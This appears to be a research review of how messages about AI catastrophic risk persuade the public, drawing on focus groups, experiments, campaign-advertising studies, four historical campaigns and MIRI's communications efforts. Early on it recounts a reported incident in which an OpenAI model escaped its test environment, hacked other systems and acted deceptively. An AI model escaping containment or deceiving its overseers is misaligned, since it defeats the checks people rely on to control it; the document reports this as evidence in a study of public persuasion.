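The newest test does not meet this standard. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial while they listened to show how they responded to each passage. The researchers began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation.

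In the first round, the script supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" because it gave a real example to participants who might otherwise have dismissed the later warnings as fearmongering.

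Besides the change in the script, two other changes between the rounds could also explain the result. The researchers added an admission that the risk sounds like science fiction, and they replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more successful claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious gives no sample size and reports no control group, and discussion in a focus group can sway its quieter members. The finding is a good hypothesis to test in an experiment.

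Engagious also found that first-round participants supported six policy interventions whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals in its recommended script include government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, a way to switch systems off in a crisis, and stronger export controls on AI chips. An organisation that wants only a testing law may therefore not need to convince voters that AI could kill everyone. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government could enforce them.

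Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the comparison.

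The existential headlines worked in the sense that they changed people's beliefs. On a five-point scale, they raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A 0.28-point increase is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point while the rest did not change. On a ten-point scale, the third study found an increase of 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

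These effects are modest, and Hoes and Gilardi measured them immediately after people had read a few headlines. The results show that the theme can affect people, but provide little evidence about whether those people would join a campaign. The study included a petition among its measures, but the article concentrates on beliefs about risks.

An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential and catastrophic risk from AI with a control. All three raised support for regulation. Fearful messages increased people's sense of the risk most, but hopeful messages increased support for regulation most, because they also made people think that regulation could work. Fearful messages had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Campaigners may therefore do better with a hopeful message when they want to pass a bill and a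 fearful one when they want a pause.

The finding about hope agrees with *UK Compass*, a British opinion study that used dial tests to compare five policy messages about AI. The strongest of these named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. Many warnings about extinction leave out what should be done or are vague about it.

Smaller studies offer ideas for wording but little firm evidence about what works. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 people one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned. But Wilson had no control group, and he asked people directly how the text had changed them, which encourages them to report a change. Twenty of the participants were friends and family.

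Results did not differ significantly between the texts. A story about gradually losing control to AI had the highest average, and an explanation of why AI systems might pursue harmful sub-goals had the lowest, but with about 25 readers per text, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 for the change in concern). Wilson reports an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect on concern, but that statistic, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the four groups differed from one another, not how much reading any of the texts changed people.

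*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which readers found stories about groups of people harmed by AI more vivid than stories about a single victim. Vividness appeared to explain the stories' effect on concern. This finding is useful for writing about extinction, which has no single victim. But the researchers controlled which story people read, not how vivid it seemed, so people who were already worried may have found the stories more vivid.

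Surveys of live audiences have a different weakness, because people who choose to attend a talk on AI and extinction are probably easier to interest in the subject than the people a national campaign has to reach. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes one such survey, which organisers conducted before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026.

### Why extinction is a hard message

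Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly. People resist reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also pay less attention to information unconnected to their own lives. The team acknowledges that it inferred these explanations from research on other topics and has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

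The ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected suggest that the main obstacle is simply that people don't believe the message. Participants thought that existential harms would have roughly as much impact as immediate harms if they occurred, but that AI was much less capable of causing existential harms, and much less likely to. Seismic might reply that disbelief could be a defence against fear of death. But the conservatives in the Engagious groups had a more ordinary reason to doubt the first script, which gave them only the word of three executives they didn't trust on the subject.

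Campaigners should talk about something else if the thought of death itself repels people, because better evidence will not help. If people instead doubt that the danger is real, a documented incident may persuade them more than any choice of tone.

The Seismic paper contains an argument for the second view. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it was about mass death. According to the paper, it succeeded because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The paper finds a similar pattern in internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the summit at Bletchley Park, then rose in August 2025 with news about the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

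An AI system breaking out of a test is much less terrible than either example, and nobody has shown that such an event changes opinions in a large sample. Still, the Seismic message test took place nine months before the Hugging Face incident, when campaigners had few real events to point to. Extinction's ranking against other themes may have changed since then.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

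Critics of the AI safety movement argue that extinction messages, if they do work, draw attention away from discrimination, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this claim.

The studies found no consistent sign that reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In the first study, headlines about existential risk slightly raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The strongest evidence for distraction came from the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The third study, which was larger, found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily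 have been chance.

The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, testing them all at the usual 5% level would still produce three or four false positives. Reporting only the second study would have made the case for distraction look much stronger than it is.

The result makes sense if people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. Clearer Thinking found that one underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in answers about its 16 concerns, so someone who worries about job losses is also likely to worry about plagiarism or scams. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks formed distinct factors in their data. These findings are compatible, because people can tell two dangers apart and still tend to fear both.

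Neither study covers what happens inside institutions, so critics who complained about distraction there have not yet had an answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if voters can worry about several things at once, a legislature can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a limited budget.

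### How well professionals predict persuasion

A group might hope to save the money and time of testing messages by hiring someone with good instincts. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, examined whether such instincts exist. They measured the effects of 172 written messages on 21 political issues by comparing people who had read each message with a control group who had read none. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict which messages would persuade.

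Political practitioners were no better than the public at predicting which messages persuade, and both groups did barely better than chance. Of the practitioners, 91% had been directly involved in developing messages, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, by contrast, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes and behaviour towards masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results. Specialists may do better in a field where they know the previous experiments than across 21 political issues. But all three groups expected larger effects than the messages produced, so even a specialist who ranks messages correctly may promise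 too large an effect.

The forecasts may have been poor because all competent messages work about equally well, in which case nobody can rank them and a wrong choice makes almost no difference. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on this point. It analyses 146 randomised experiments that campaigns on the American left paid a company called Swayable to run during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The experiments tested 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. The paper uses Swayable's complete archive, so campaigns could not hide the tests that went badly.

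The table shows how much the average advertisement changed people's choice of candidate when Swayable asked them immediately afterwards. The standard deviation measures how far the true effects of different advertisements typically lay from that average.

| Elections | Average effect, in percentage points | Standard deviation | Effect of an advertisement one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
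| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The differences are small in absolute terms, and Hewitt and colleagues expect real advertising to have much smaller effects than these tests. But the differences are large relative to the average effect. An advertisement one standard deviation above average would win between 38% and 65% more votes than an average one shown to the same number of viewers. A campaign that shows a poorly chosen advertisement to millions can therefore miss out on many votes.

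Rules of thumb did not predict which advertisements worked better. Research assistants coded each one for features that academics or consultants consider important, including tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and pushiness. These features explained very little of the variation in the advertisements' effects. Some that were associated with stronger effects in 2018 were not in 2020, so a publicist who learned what worked in one election could have been wrong two years later.

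Stafford, commenting on the study of practitioners, argues that persuasion comes mostly from facts and evidence, and the response to the Hugging Face story fits this view. But in the archive of campaign advertisements, providing new facts did not reliably predict an ad's success. Even if Stafford's principle is sound in general, it may not help advisers choose between two factual messages about AI.

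### What testing is worth

Broockman and colleagues conclude that campaigns should gather experimental data and rely less on political experts. In *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, Grow Progress, which sells message testing, presents the same study as proof that testing is crucial. Three of Hewitt's coauthors work at Swayable, which also sells testing, and Hewitt used to work there. Their data still support the argument for testing, because campaigns cannot select better advertisements by intuition or theory if neither predicts the results.

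In their simulations, the best policy was often to spend more than 10% of a media budget on experiments. By a rough calculation, if a campaign spends a tenth of its budget on testing and finds an advertisement one standard deviation above average, spending the rest on that advertisement gains between 24% and 49% more votes than spending the whole budget on an average one.

This assumes that the tests pick the right advertisement, which can require a very large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two messages, a simple experiment needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people for each message, where *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The half-point difference between a good and an average advertisement in 2020 is 0.01 standard deviations of an evenly divided vote, so detecting it would require about 160,000 people per advertisement. The average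 experiment in Swayable's archive had about 3,400 people in total. Asking people for their opinions beforehand reduces the number needed, and a campaign can benefit from a noisy test even if it isn't certain which advertisement is better, but a single small test can easily favour the wrong one.

AI safety groups may find opinions easier to change than political parties do, because most people have thought less about AI policy than about which party they support. If support for an audit law differed by 0.1 standard deviations between two messages, a test with about 1,600 people per message would be enough to detect the difference. A national organisation could afford such a test before a large advertising campaign. A local group with $5,000 to spend on advertisements probably could not recover the cost, and would do better to use other people's results. Hewitt and colleagues similarly found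 that testing mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisement widely.

Choosing what to measure deserves as much care as choosing the sample. An organisation that wants people to email a senate committee about a bill could randomly show them a message about jobs, a message about extinction supported by a real incident, or no message about AI. It could then record support for the bill, count how many people send an email, and measure support again a month later. This would test the Seismic result directly. The extinction message might again do worse than the jobs message, but the organisation would know by how much, and whether the extinction message did better than no message about AI.

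Experiments can't find the best message for a very small audience, such as 12 officials who write testing rules. In an online discussion about focus groups for AI safety, one sceptic argued that government departments, think tanks and academic groups each respond to different arguments, and that people discover these by working with them. A specialist who has worked with such an audience for years may know things that no survey would reveal. The studies of prediction tested guesses about how messages would affect the general public, so they give no reason to dismiss that kind of knowledge.

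## What happened when other movements gave communicators a part in strategy?

Evidence about communicators' role in strategy has to come from history. Experiments can measure a message's effect on readers within minutes, but a strategy takes years to play out, and nobody can randomly assign strategies to whole movements. In four well-known American campaigns, publicists, advertisers or opinion researchers worked close to the people in charge. The campaigns differ in how much the communicators decided and in how well the facts behind them have held up.

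### Nuclear winter, 1983

In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block half or more of the midday sunlight. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues then predicted that a war of 5,000 megatons (an explosive force equal to five billion tons of TNT) would cool land in the Northern Hemisphere to about −23°C after three weeks and keep it below freezing for three months. Turco named this "nuclear winter".

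Scientists also set the political aim. Sagan, already famous for the television series *Cosmos*, wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday supplement *Parade*, Sagan (1983) told readers that the Earth had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more, so there were far more nuclear weapons than deterrence could require.

Accounts differ over who proposed the Washington conference where Sagan presented the nuclear winter theory to scientists and officials. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, calls it Sagan's idea. According to Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of a book on scientific controversies, groups worried about nuclear war approached the scientists in 1982, who agreed only on condition that other experts review the work first. A publicist did not choose the aim in either account.

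Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the organisers hired the PR firm Porter & Novelli in April 1983, six months before the conference. The campaign eventually cost $100,000, according to the article. Powell reports that the firm promoted the conference, recruited artists to picture a nuclear winter and arranged a satellite link with scientists in Moscow. Jack Porter, the firm's chairman, also described efforts to win coverage in *Parade* and on Phil Donahue's talk show. Most of this was execution, but the Moscow link went beyond it, because a warning from scientists on both sides of the Cold War was harder to dismiss as propaganda.

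The timetable caused lasting trouble. Scientists reviewed the work at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April. *Parade*, with a circulation of 30 million, carried Sagan's article on 30 October, and the conference opened the next day. *Science* did not publish the paper until 23 December. Other press offices had joined in by then. The National Center for Atmospheric Research's *Aftermath of Nuclear War* (1983), a tip sheet for reporters dated 27 October, called drastic climate effects likely, but then stated without qualification that soot and dust would cause subfreezing temperatures.

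Critics accused Sagan of putting publicity before science, which is only partly fair. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that *Science* had accepted the paper, so he was not escaping review. But the public heard its frightening conclusion 54 days before most scientists could check the published calculations.

The emphasis on worst cases seems to have come from the scientists rather than the publicists. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, a study of how science and politics mixed in the dispute, finds it in the scientific papers. One paper included a scenario in which only 100 megatons caused severe cooling, but it assumed 1,000 weapons, all exploding over cities. Readers often took it to mean that any war of that size would freeze the planet. Martin thinks that any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn few cities and probably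 cause little cooling. The paper also suggested a sharp threshold above which severe effects would begin, and Sagan used it to argue for cutting the world's arsenals below that level. Later researchers rejected or qualified the threshold.

The team acknowledged in the body of the paper that the oceans would moderate the cooling, but the abstract and tables emphasized land temperatures. Even *Reason*, while attacking the paper, reported −23°C as the average for the whole Northern Hemisphere.

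A companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others used a war of 10,000 megatons as its main case. It raised the possibility of human extinction only in its summary and conclusion, and did not explain how everyone would die. Martin's counterexample is Tasmania, a Southern Hemisphere island with hydroelectric power, many sheep and a modest human population.

The arithmetic also left plenty of room for error. The scientists estimated the smoke roughly as follows:

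smoke = area set alight × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × share of burned fuel that becomes smoke

If each of these four estimates were double the true value, the total would be 16 times too high. Some critics, including the US Defense Nuclear Agency, thought the total was about ten times too high. A responsible summary would have given a range, which a publicist who knew only the headline temperature could not have supplied.

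The conference organisers tried to protect the scientists' credibility by excluding policy. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a successful first strike would be suicidal, Sagan replied that this was a policy question. When pressed, he said that "Nation A" would have committed suicide even if "Nation B" never retaliated. Martin argues that scientists had already made policy choices in the scenarios they picked and the results they put first, and that calling all of this science made those choices harder to discuss.

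The public campaign gave people little to do. A box in the *Parade* article, headed "Something you can do", suggested writing to Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. Powell points out how small this looked beside the danger. He also reports that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, so the coverage in late 1983 did not make war seem more likely. The US Department of Defense accepted that nuclear winter was serious and concluded that it confirmed the need for military strength. The argument may have had more effect in Moscow, where, according to Martin, scientists close to Mikhail Gorbachev seem to have used it to influence disarmament proposals.

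In 1986 two prominent researchers, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, concluded that "nuclear autumn" was a better description than "nuclear winter". They still expected serious effects, including major crop failures, but thought human extinction was improbable. Critics of the theory also had problems with accuracy. Russell Seitz, who criticized it on political and technical grounds, quoted eminent physicists harshly dismissing it. When Martin wrote to them, Jonathan Katz confirmed his words, Richard Feynman could not remember, and Freeman Dyson did not believe he had said what Seitz attributed to him.

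Four decades later, scientists still disagree about the size of the effect, though the mechanism is better supported than the confident 1983 forecast. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, finds large uncertainties about what would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), Ross writes that studies largely agree that enough soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling, but disagree on whether it would get there. He adds that university scientists have generally predicted severe effects and weapons laboratories have generally doubted them.

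### Alar, 1989

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, wanted the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban it along with several other pesticides. In February 1989 the NRDC published *Intolerable Risk*, a report on pesticides in children's food.

The NRDC set the goal, but its PR firm, Fenton Communications, played a large part in deciding how to pursue it. David Fenton gave CBS's *60 Minutes* the exclusive right to break the report's findings, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *An Unhappy Anniversary*, a critical account from a group that disputes many such health warnings. The firm also developed public service announcements featuring an actress, according to SourceWatch's *Alar and apples*. About 40 million people watched the broadcast on 26 February.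 Parents poured away apple juice, some school districts stopped serving apples, and sales fell sharply.

The campaign reduced a broad argument about pesticides to one chemical on one fruit. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which is sympathetic to the NRDC, stresses that the report covered much more than Alar. It is unclear whether Fenton, the NRDC or the television producers did most to narrow the subject. The narrow focus made the issue easy to grasp and made the campaign's reputation depend on the risk estimate for Alar.

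The campaign probably got Alar withdrawn about a year sooner. Uniroyal, the manufacturer, stopped selling it for food crops in the United States in June 1989, but the EPA had already announced on 1 February, before the broadcast, that use on apples would end in mid-1990. *HuffPost* describes this announcement as an 18-month extension of Uniroyal's licence, while the American Council on Science and Health describes it as an order to phase Alar out. Both descriptions fit a decision to end use at a later date. The Los Angeles Times (1994) also reports that the industry was already moving away from Alar, and that the three largest makers of baby food said they used apples grown without it. The campaign may have had wider effects on pesticide policy, but the withdrawal of Alar is poor evidence for them.

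The claim about cancer is harder to judge, because critics and defenders often answered different questions. An EPA official had said that lifetime exposure to UDMH, a chemical that forms when Alar breaks down, would cause about 45 cancers per million people, and the agency normally treated one per million as negligible. The EPA therefore had grounds to remove Alar by its own standard, even though it accused the NRDC of relying on poor data.

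The EPA's figure was uncertain. In one study, 80% of the male mice died early because the dose of UDMH was poisonous, and the agency acknowledged that such large doses made the study questionable. If the figure was right and 250 million Americans had been exposed for life, 45 cases per million would mean 11,250 cancers, which is a good reason for a regulator to act. One person's lifetime risk would be about 1 in 22,000. If the risk built up evenly over 70 years, a week's exposure would add about 1 in 80 million. Young children may be more vulnerable, but even if their risk were ten times higher, a week would add about 1 in 8 million.

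A ban could therefore be sensible even though pouring away the juice already in the refrigerator made almost no difference. The campaign wanted regulators to act, but many viewers evidently took it as an emergency warning to parents. Someone responsible for the technical content should have asked for a plain statement that the danger came from years of exposure.

The backlash focused on Fenton as much as on the chemistry. In a memo after the campaign, he credited a "sea change in public opinion" to a "carefully planned media campaign" that his firm had conceived and carried out with the NRDC. The Wall Street Journal's *How a PR Firm Executed the Alar Scare* (1989) printed extracts from the memo. The planning was ordinary professional work, but Fenton's account of it helped critics portray a scientific warning as a publicist's invention. The Washington Examiner's *Scaremonger* (1996) still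 used Alar as the chief evidence against him and accused the campaign of nearly wrecking the apple industry.

### The "truth" campaign against youth smoking

In 1998 the Florida Department of Health started a programme called "truth" to reduce smoking among teenagers. The American Legacy Foundation launched a national campaign with the same name in 2000. The foundation was a charity that 46 states and the largest cigarette companies had agreed to create as part of a legal settlement. Public officials and health organisations had therefore set the goal before the advertisers began.

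The advertisers behind the Florida campaign decided to turn teenagers against the tobacco industry. Earlier campaigns had often warned teenagers that smoking kills, but many teenage smokers already knew this, and some smoked partly to defy adults. The Florida campaign offered them the industry as something else to defy. The national advertisements took the same approach. According to *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, they featured risk-taking young people who looked as if they might smoke, and many dealt with the industry's marketing and its efforts to obscure the health effects of smoking.

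This changed the campaign's opponent, its spokespeople and what a teenager gained by agreeing, as well as its wording. The campaign also had strong evidence, so it did not need to make an uncertain forecast sound more certain. Litigation had made internal company documents public, and in 2006 a federal court found that the major tobacco companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

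*Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* cites research which estimated that the "truth" campaign prevented more than 450,000 young people from smoking over four years and saved more money than it cost. That is about 2% of the roughly 24 million people aged 12 to 17 in the United States at the time, or less if children who turned 12 during those years are included. Smoking in this age group fell from 23% at the launch to 9% in 2013, but most of that fall must have had other causes, such as higher cigarette prices.

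*Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, a systematic review, found that most studies of media campaigns for young people reported 20% to 40% lower odds of starting to smoke. If 20 in 100 teenagers would otherwise start, the odds are 20 to 80. Cutting those odds by 20% would reduce the number who start to about 17 in 100, and a 40% cut would reduce it to about 13.

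The same review found that large campaigns about industry deception reduced smoking, but so did some smaller campaigns with other content, which suggests that attacking the industry was not the only approach that worked. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) found that young people exposed to a later government campaign about how smoking harms the smoker had lower odds of starting. These studies are stronger evidence for well-funded advertising to teenagers than for any particular message.

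Many researchers surveyed teenagers only once and compared those who remembered the anti-smoking advertisements with those who did not. Teenagers who already dislike smoking may remember the advertisements better, which would make the campaign look more effective than it was. Following the same teenagers over time helps, but some drop out, and those who do may be more likely to smoke.

*Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* used data from 2000 to 2017 and found no evidence that seeing the advertisements at 18 affected whether people started smoking in the next year or two. The campaign mainly targeted people aged 12 to 17, so it could have prevented some from starting at 14 without affecting those who reached 18 as non-smokers. But the researchers suspect that its effects faded, in which case some of the 450,000 may have started smoking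 later.

Florida's campaign against teenage smoking lost most of its money even though its evaluators admired it. The advertisers had a plan for persuading teenagers, but the programme's survival depended on legislators. Its budget began at $78 million. According to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, the state cut this to $38.7 million in 1999–2000, then to $7.1 million, and provided only $1 million in 2003.

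### From rights to commitment in the marriage campaign

By 2009, campaigners for same-sex marriage had lost 30 statewide votes, including the one on California's Proposition 8, which took away same-sex couples' right to marry there. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Funding Research for Advocacy* describes an advertisement in which one woman asked another whether she was really willing to take away rights. Polls repeatedly showed that such advertisements resonated with viewers, but the campaigns still lost because liking a message is different from being persuaded by it, a difference that also appears in experiments.

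Organisations such as Freedom to Marry kept the goal of legal marriage and asked researchers why voters resisted it. In 2009 the think tank Third Way and a polling firm asked Americans what marriage meant to them, and according to Third Way's *Why Marriage Matters*, they used words such as "commitment", "responsibility" and "fidelity". The pollster Lisa Grove then reviewed more than 85 studies from about six states. HuffPost's *The Marriage Movement's Secret Weapon* recounts that groups that often guarded their data had agreed to share it. Grove concluded that talk of rights strengthened a suspicion that gay couples did not understand what marriage was about.

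Third Way's *Commitment* describes a poll that seemed to confirm this. More than three-fifths of people who thought gay couples wanted to marry for rights and benefits were uncomfortable with the idea, while more than three-fifths of those who thought the motive was love and commitment were comfortable with it. The researchers concluded that arguments about rights appealed to existing supporters, but that the undecided middle needed to hear about commitment.

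The poll does not prove that changing the perceived motive would change anyone's position. People who already disliked same-sex marriage may have been more likely to assume that couples wanted it for tax breaks. An experiment could have distinguished between the two explanations, but the poll measured both opinions at the same time.

The research changed the message and who delivered it. Advocates stopped listing legal benefits and told stories about couples who had promised to care for each other. In OpenGlobalRights' *It's all in the frame*, a campaigner describes also invoking the Golden Rule, appealing to freedom in a way that suited Republicans, and adding speakers such as parents standing up for their children. The new message left out that couples also wanted legal protections, but it made no false claim about why people marry, and the missing facts were easy to find.

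In November 2012 voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage, and Minnesota's voters rejected a constitutional ban. Third Way's *Marriage Equality* credits the commitment message and says marriage equality "swept to victory in all four states". That overstates the result in Minnesota, where the vote did not make same-sex marriage legal. Third Way also commissioned the poll behind The Advocate's *Poll Discovers How Marriage Won Washington* (2012), so the organisation that promoted the strategy supplied much of the evidence for its success.

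It is hard to tell how much a new message contributed to Maine's approval of same-sex marriage in 2012. Voters there had overturned a same-sex marriage law by 53% to 47% in 2009. The message changed between the two votes, but the second vote also coincided with a presidential election, which brings out a different electorate. President Obama had endorsed same-sex marriage that May, and national opinion had been moving toward support for years.

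The law had changed too. Eskridge, a legal scholar, traces how 35 states came to recognise same-sex marriage, some through courts and others through legislatures. Many gave couples limited rights first. Washington granted some domestic partnership rights in 2007 and Maryland in 2008, so voters in both states had years to see the consequences before they decided on marriage. The commitment message may have helped win close votes in 2012, but it cannot explain a shift that began before anybody adopted it, and no study has measured how many votes it added.

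Hunter (2019), another legal scholar, regards voter-tested storytelling as a major innovation but doubts that every movement can copy it. Same-sex marriage did not require redistributing money or making government more open, and those demands may be harder to win with stories. AI safety groups that want companies to pay for testing and disclose the results are making demands closer to these.

### Comparing the four campaigns

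| Campaign | Who set the goal | What communicators decided | What followed | Did the factual claims hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Scientists, above all Sagan | Promotion, pictures, parts of the conference | Wide attention, little clear change in US policy | The mechanism largely did; the size of the effect remains disputed |
| Alar | NRDC | Much of the media plan, including the television exclusive | Withdrawal about a year early, then a long backlash | The EPA also found a risk above its limit; its size was uncertain and the public alarm excessive |
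| "truth" | Public officials and health organisations | Opponent, speakers and style | Probably fewer young smokers, at least for a time | Yes, with strong documentary evidence |
| Same-sex marriage | LGBT organisations | Central argument and choice of speakers | Victories in 2012, with several other causes | The message was true but left out legal benefits |

Communicators did not choose the ultimate goal in any of these campaigns. They mostly influenced how to reach it, and in the "truth" and marriage campaigns they made decisions that went well beyond wording. The cases therefore offer some support for involving communicators before a group has decided how to pursue its goal, but almost no evidence about what happens when communicators choose the goal.

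These cases also cannot show how often such partnerships succeed, because historians and campaigners remember the ones that attracted attention. Suppose 100 movements give communicators a part in strategy and 100 do not, and four in each group become famous. Someone who studied only the four famous movements with communicators would find a communicator involved in every success, even though involving them had made no difference. The study would leave out the 96 forgotten movements that had communicators and the four that succeeded without them.

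The surviving accounts are also biased, because Porter, Fenton and Third Way all had commercial or institutional reasons to stress their own influence, and Fenton's critics had political reasons to believe his claims. Researchers could get better evidence by choosing a list of campaigns before knowing the results and recording who made which decisions.

Nuclear winter is the closest precedent for an AI safety group. Warnings of nuclear winter, like warnings of extinction from AI, concern a disaster nobody has observed and depend on a chain of uncertain estimates. By contrast, the anti-smoking advertisers could draw on decades of medical research and the companies' own papers. The marriage campaigners could let a couple speak truthfully about their own lives, but a moving story about a dangerous AI system can still be technically wrong.

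## What has happened when AI safety groups brought them in?

Most of AI safety groups' work with communicators has happened since 2024. In the best-documented cases, MIRI built a communications team, the Center for AI Safety hired a broadcaster who left within weeks, and two residential programmes hosted online creators. Most accounts of the results come from the organisations themselves, which needed to impress donors.

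### MIRI builds a team

Early in 2024, MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of research. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it did so because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem (how to make very capable AI systems pursue the aims people intend) in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt development of the most advanced AI.

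MIRI had two people to carry out the new plan. Rob Bensinger had done most of its communications work alone since 2014, and Gretta Duleba had joined full-time in September 2023. As communications manager, Duleba was responsible for expanding and leading the team. Howe reports in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that MIRI hired Harlan Stewart as a generalist in February, and Joe Rogero and Howe as writers in late April.

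Duleba worked partly at the strategy level. In May she set out a plan to build a stock of lasting material, such as explainers and briefings, to support quick responses to the news. Communications staff also joined senior leaders in strategy sessions throughout the year. The staff already agreed on the goal of a worldwide halt, so these sessions dealt with whom MIRI should persuade and how. Howe and Rogero worked mainly at the message level. Stewart and Duleba also ran the press office, which handled execution by arranging interviews and answering journalists' questions.

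By spring Duleba had concluded that staff disagreements about the audience were a major obstacle to publishing anything. Senior researchers knew the many ways clever people, especially those in their own circle, misunderstood MIRI's arguments. The new writers were used to teaching difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences, who might struggle with a technical argument. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

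To get evidence on some of these disputes, Rogero tried several services for rapid message testing, and Duleba held long conversations with people with varying knowledge of AI. Howe reports that this work had "some success" in confirming MIRI's ideas about how people respond, but does not give the findings.

The team published less than some of its members had hoped. It missed its 2024 launch dates for a new website, partly because of problems with web developers and changes of strategy midway. The main difficulty was making the text approachable while keeping MIRI's usual precision. At the end of the year, Duleba stopped managing the team to work with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

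A slow first year is normal for a new department, but MIRI's experience shows that hiring communicators will not end an argument about the audience if nobody has agreed how to settle it. The case is weaker evidence about outside PR expertise, because Bensinger had learned the work inside MIRI and Howe describes the new writers as having a background in teaching.

### The book campaign

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI later said in a hiring notice that launching the book successfully was its communications team's only goal for that year.

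The team had about seven full-time members, including the two authors. It prepared for publication, ran the launch, handled publicity and helped assemble a large online supplement. The authors wrote the argument and gave the most prominent interviews, so the specialists worked mostly at the message and execution levels.

The table combines results from MIRI (2025), a fundraising appeal, and MIRI (2026), a newsletter.

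| Reported result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Eighth and seventh place on *New York Times* bestseller lists | Public ranking |
| Places on best-of-2025 lists from *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible | Public editorial choices |
| Millions of views for the authors' interviews and appearances | MIRI's estimate |
| Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026 | Public event |
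| Several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking | MIRI's account of private remarks |
| Strangers and friends seem more aware of the danger | Impressions of MIRI staff |

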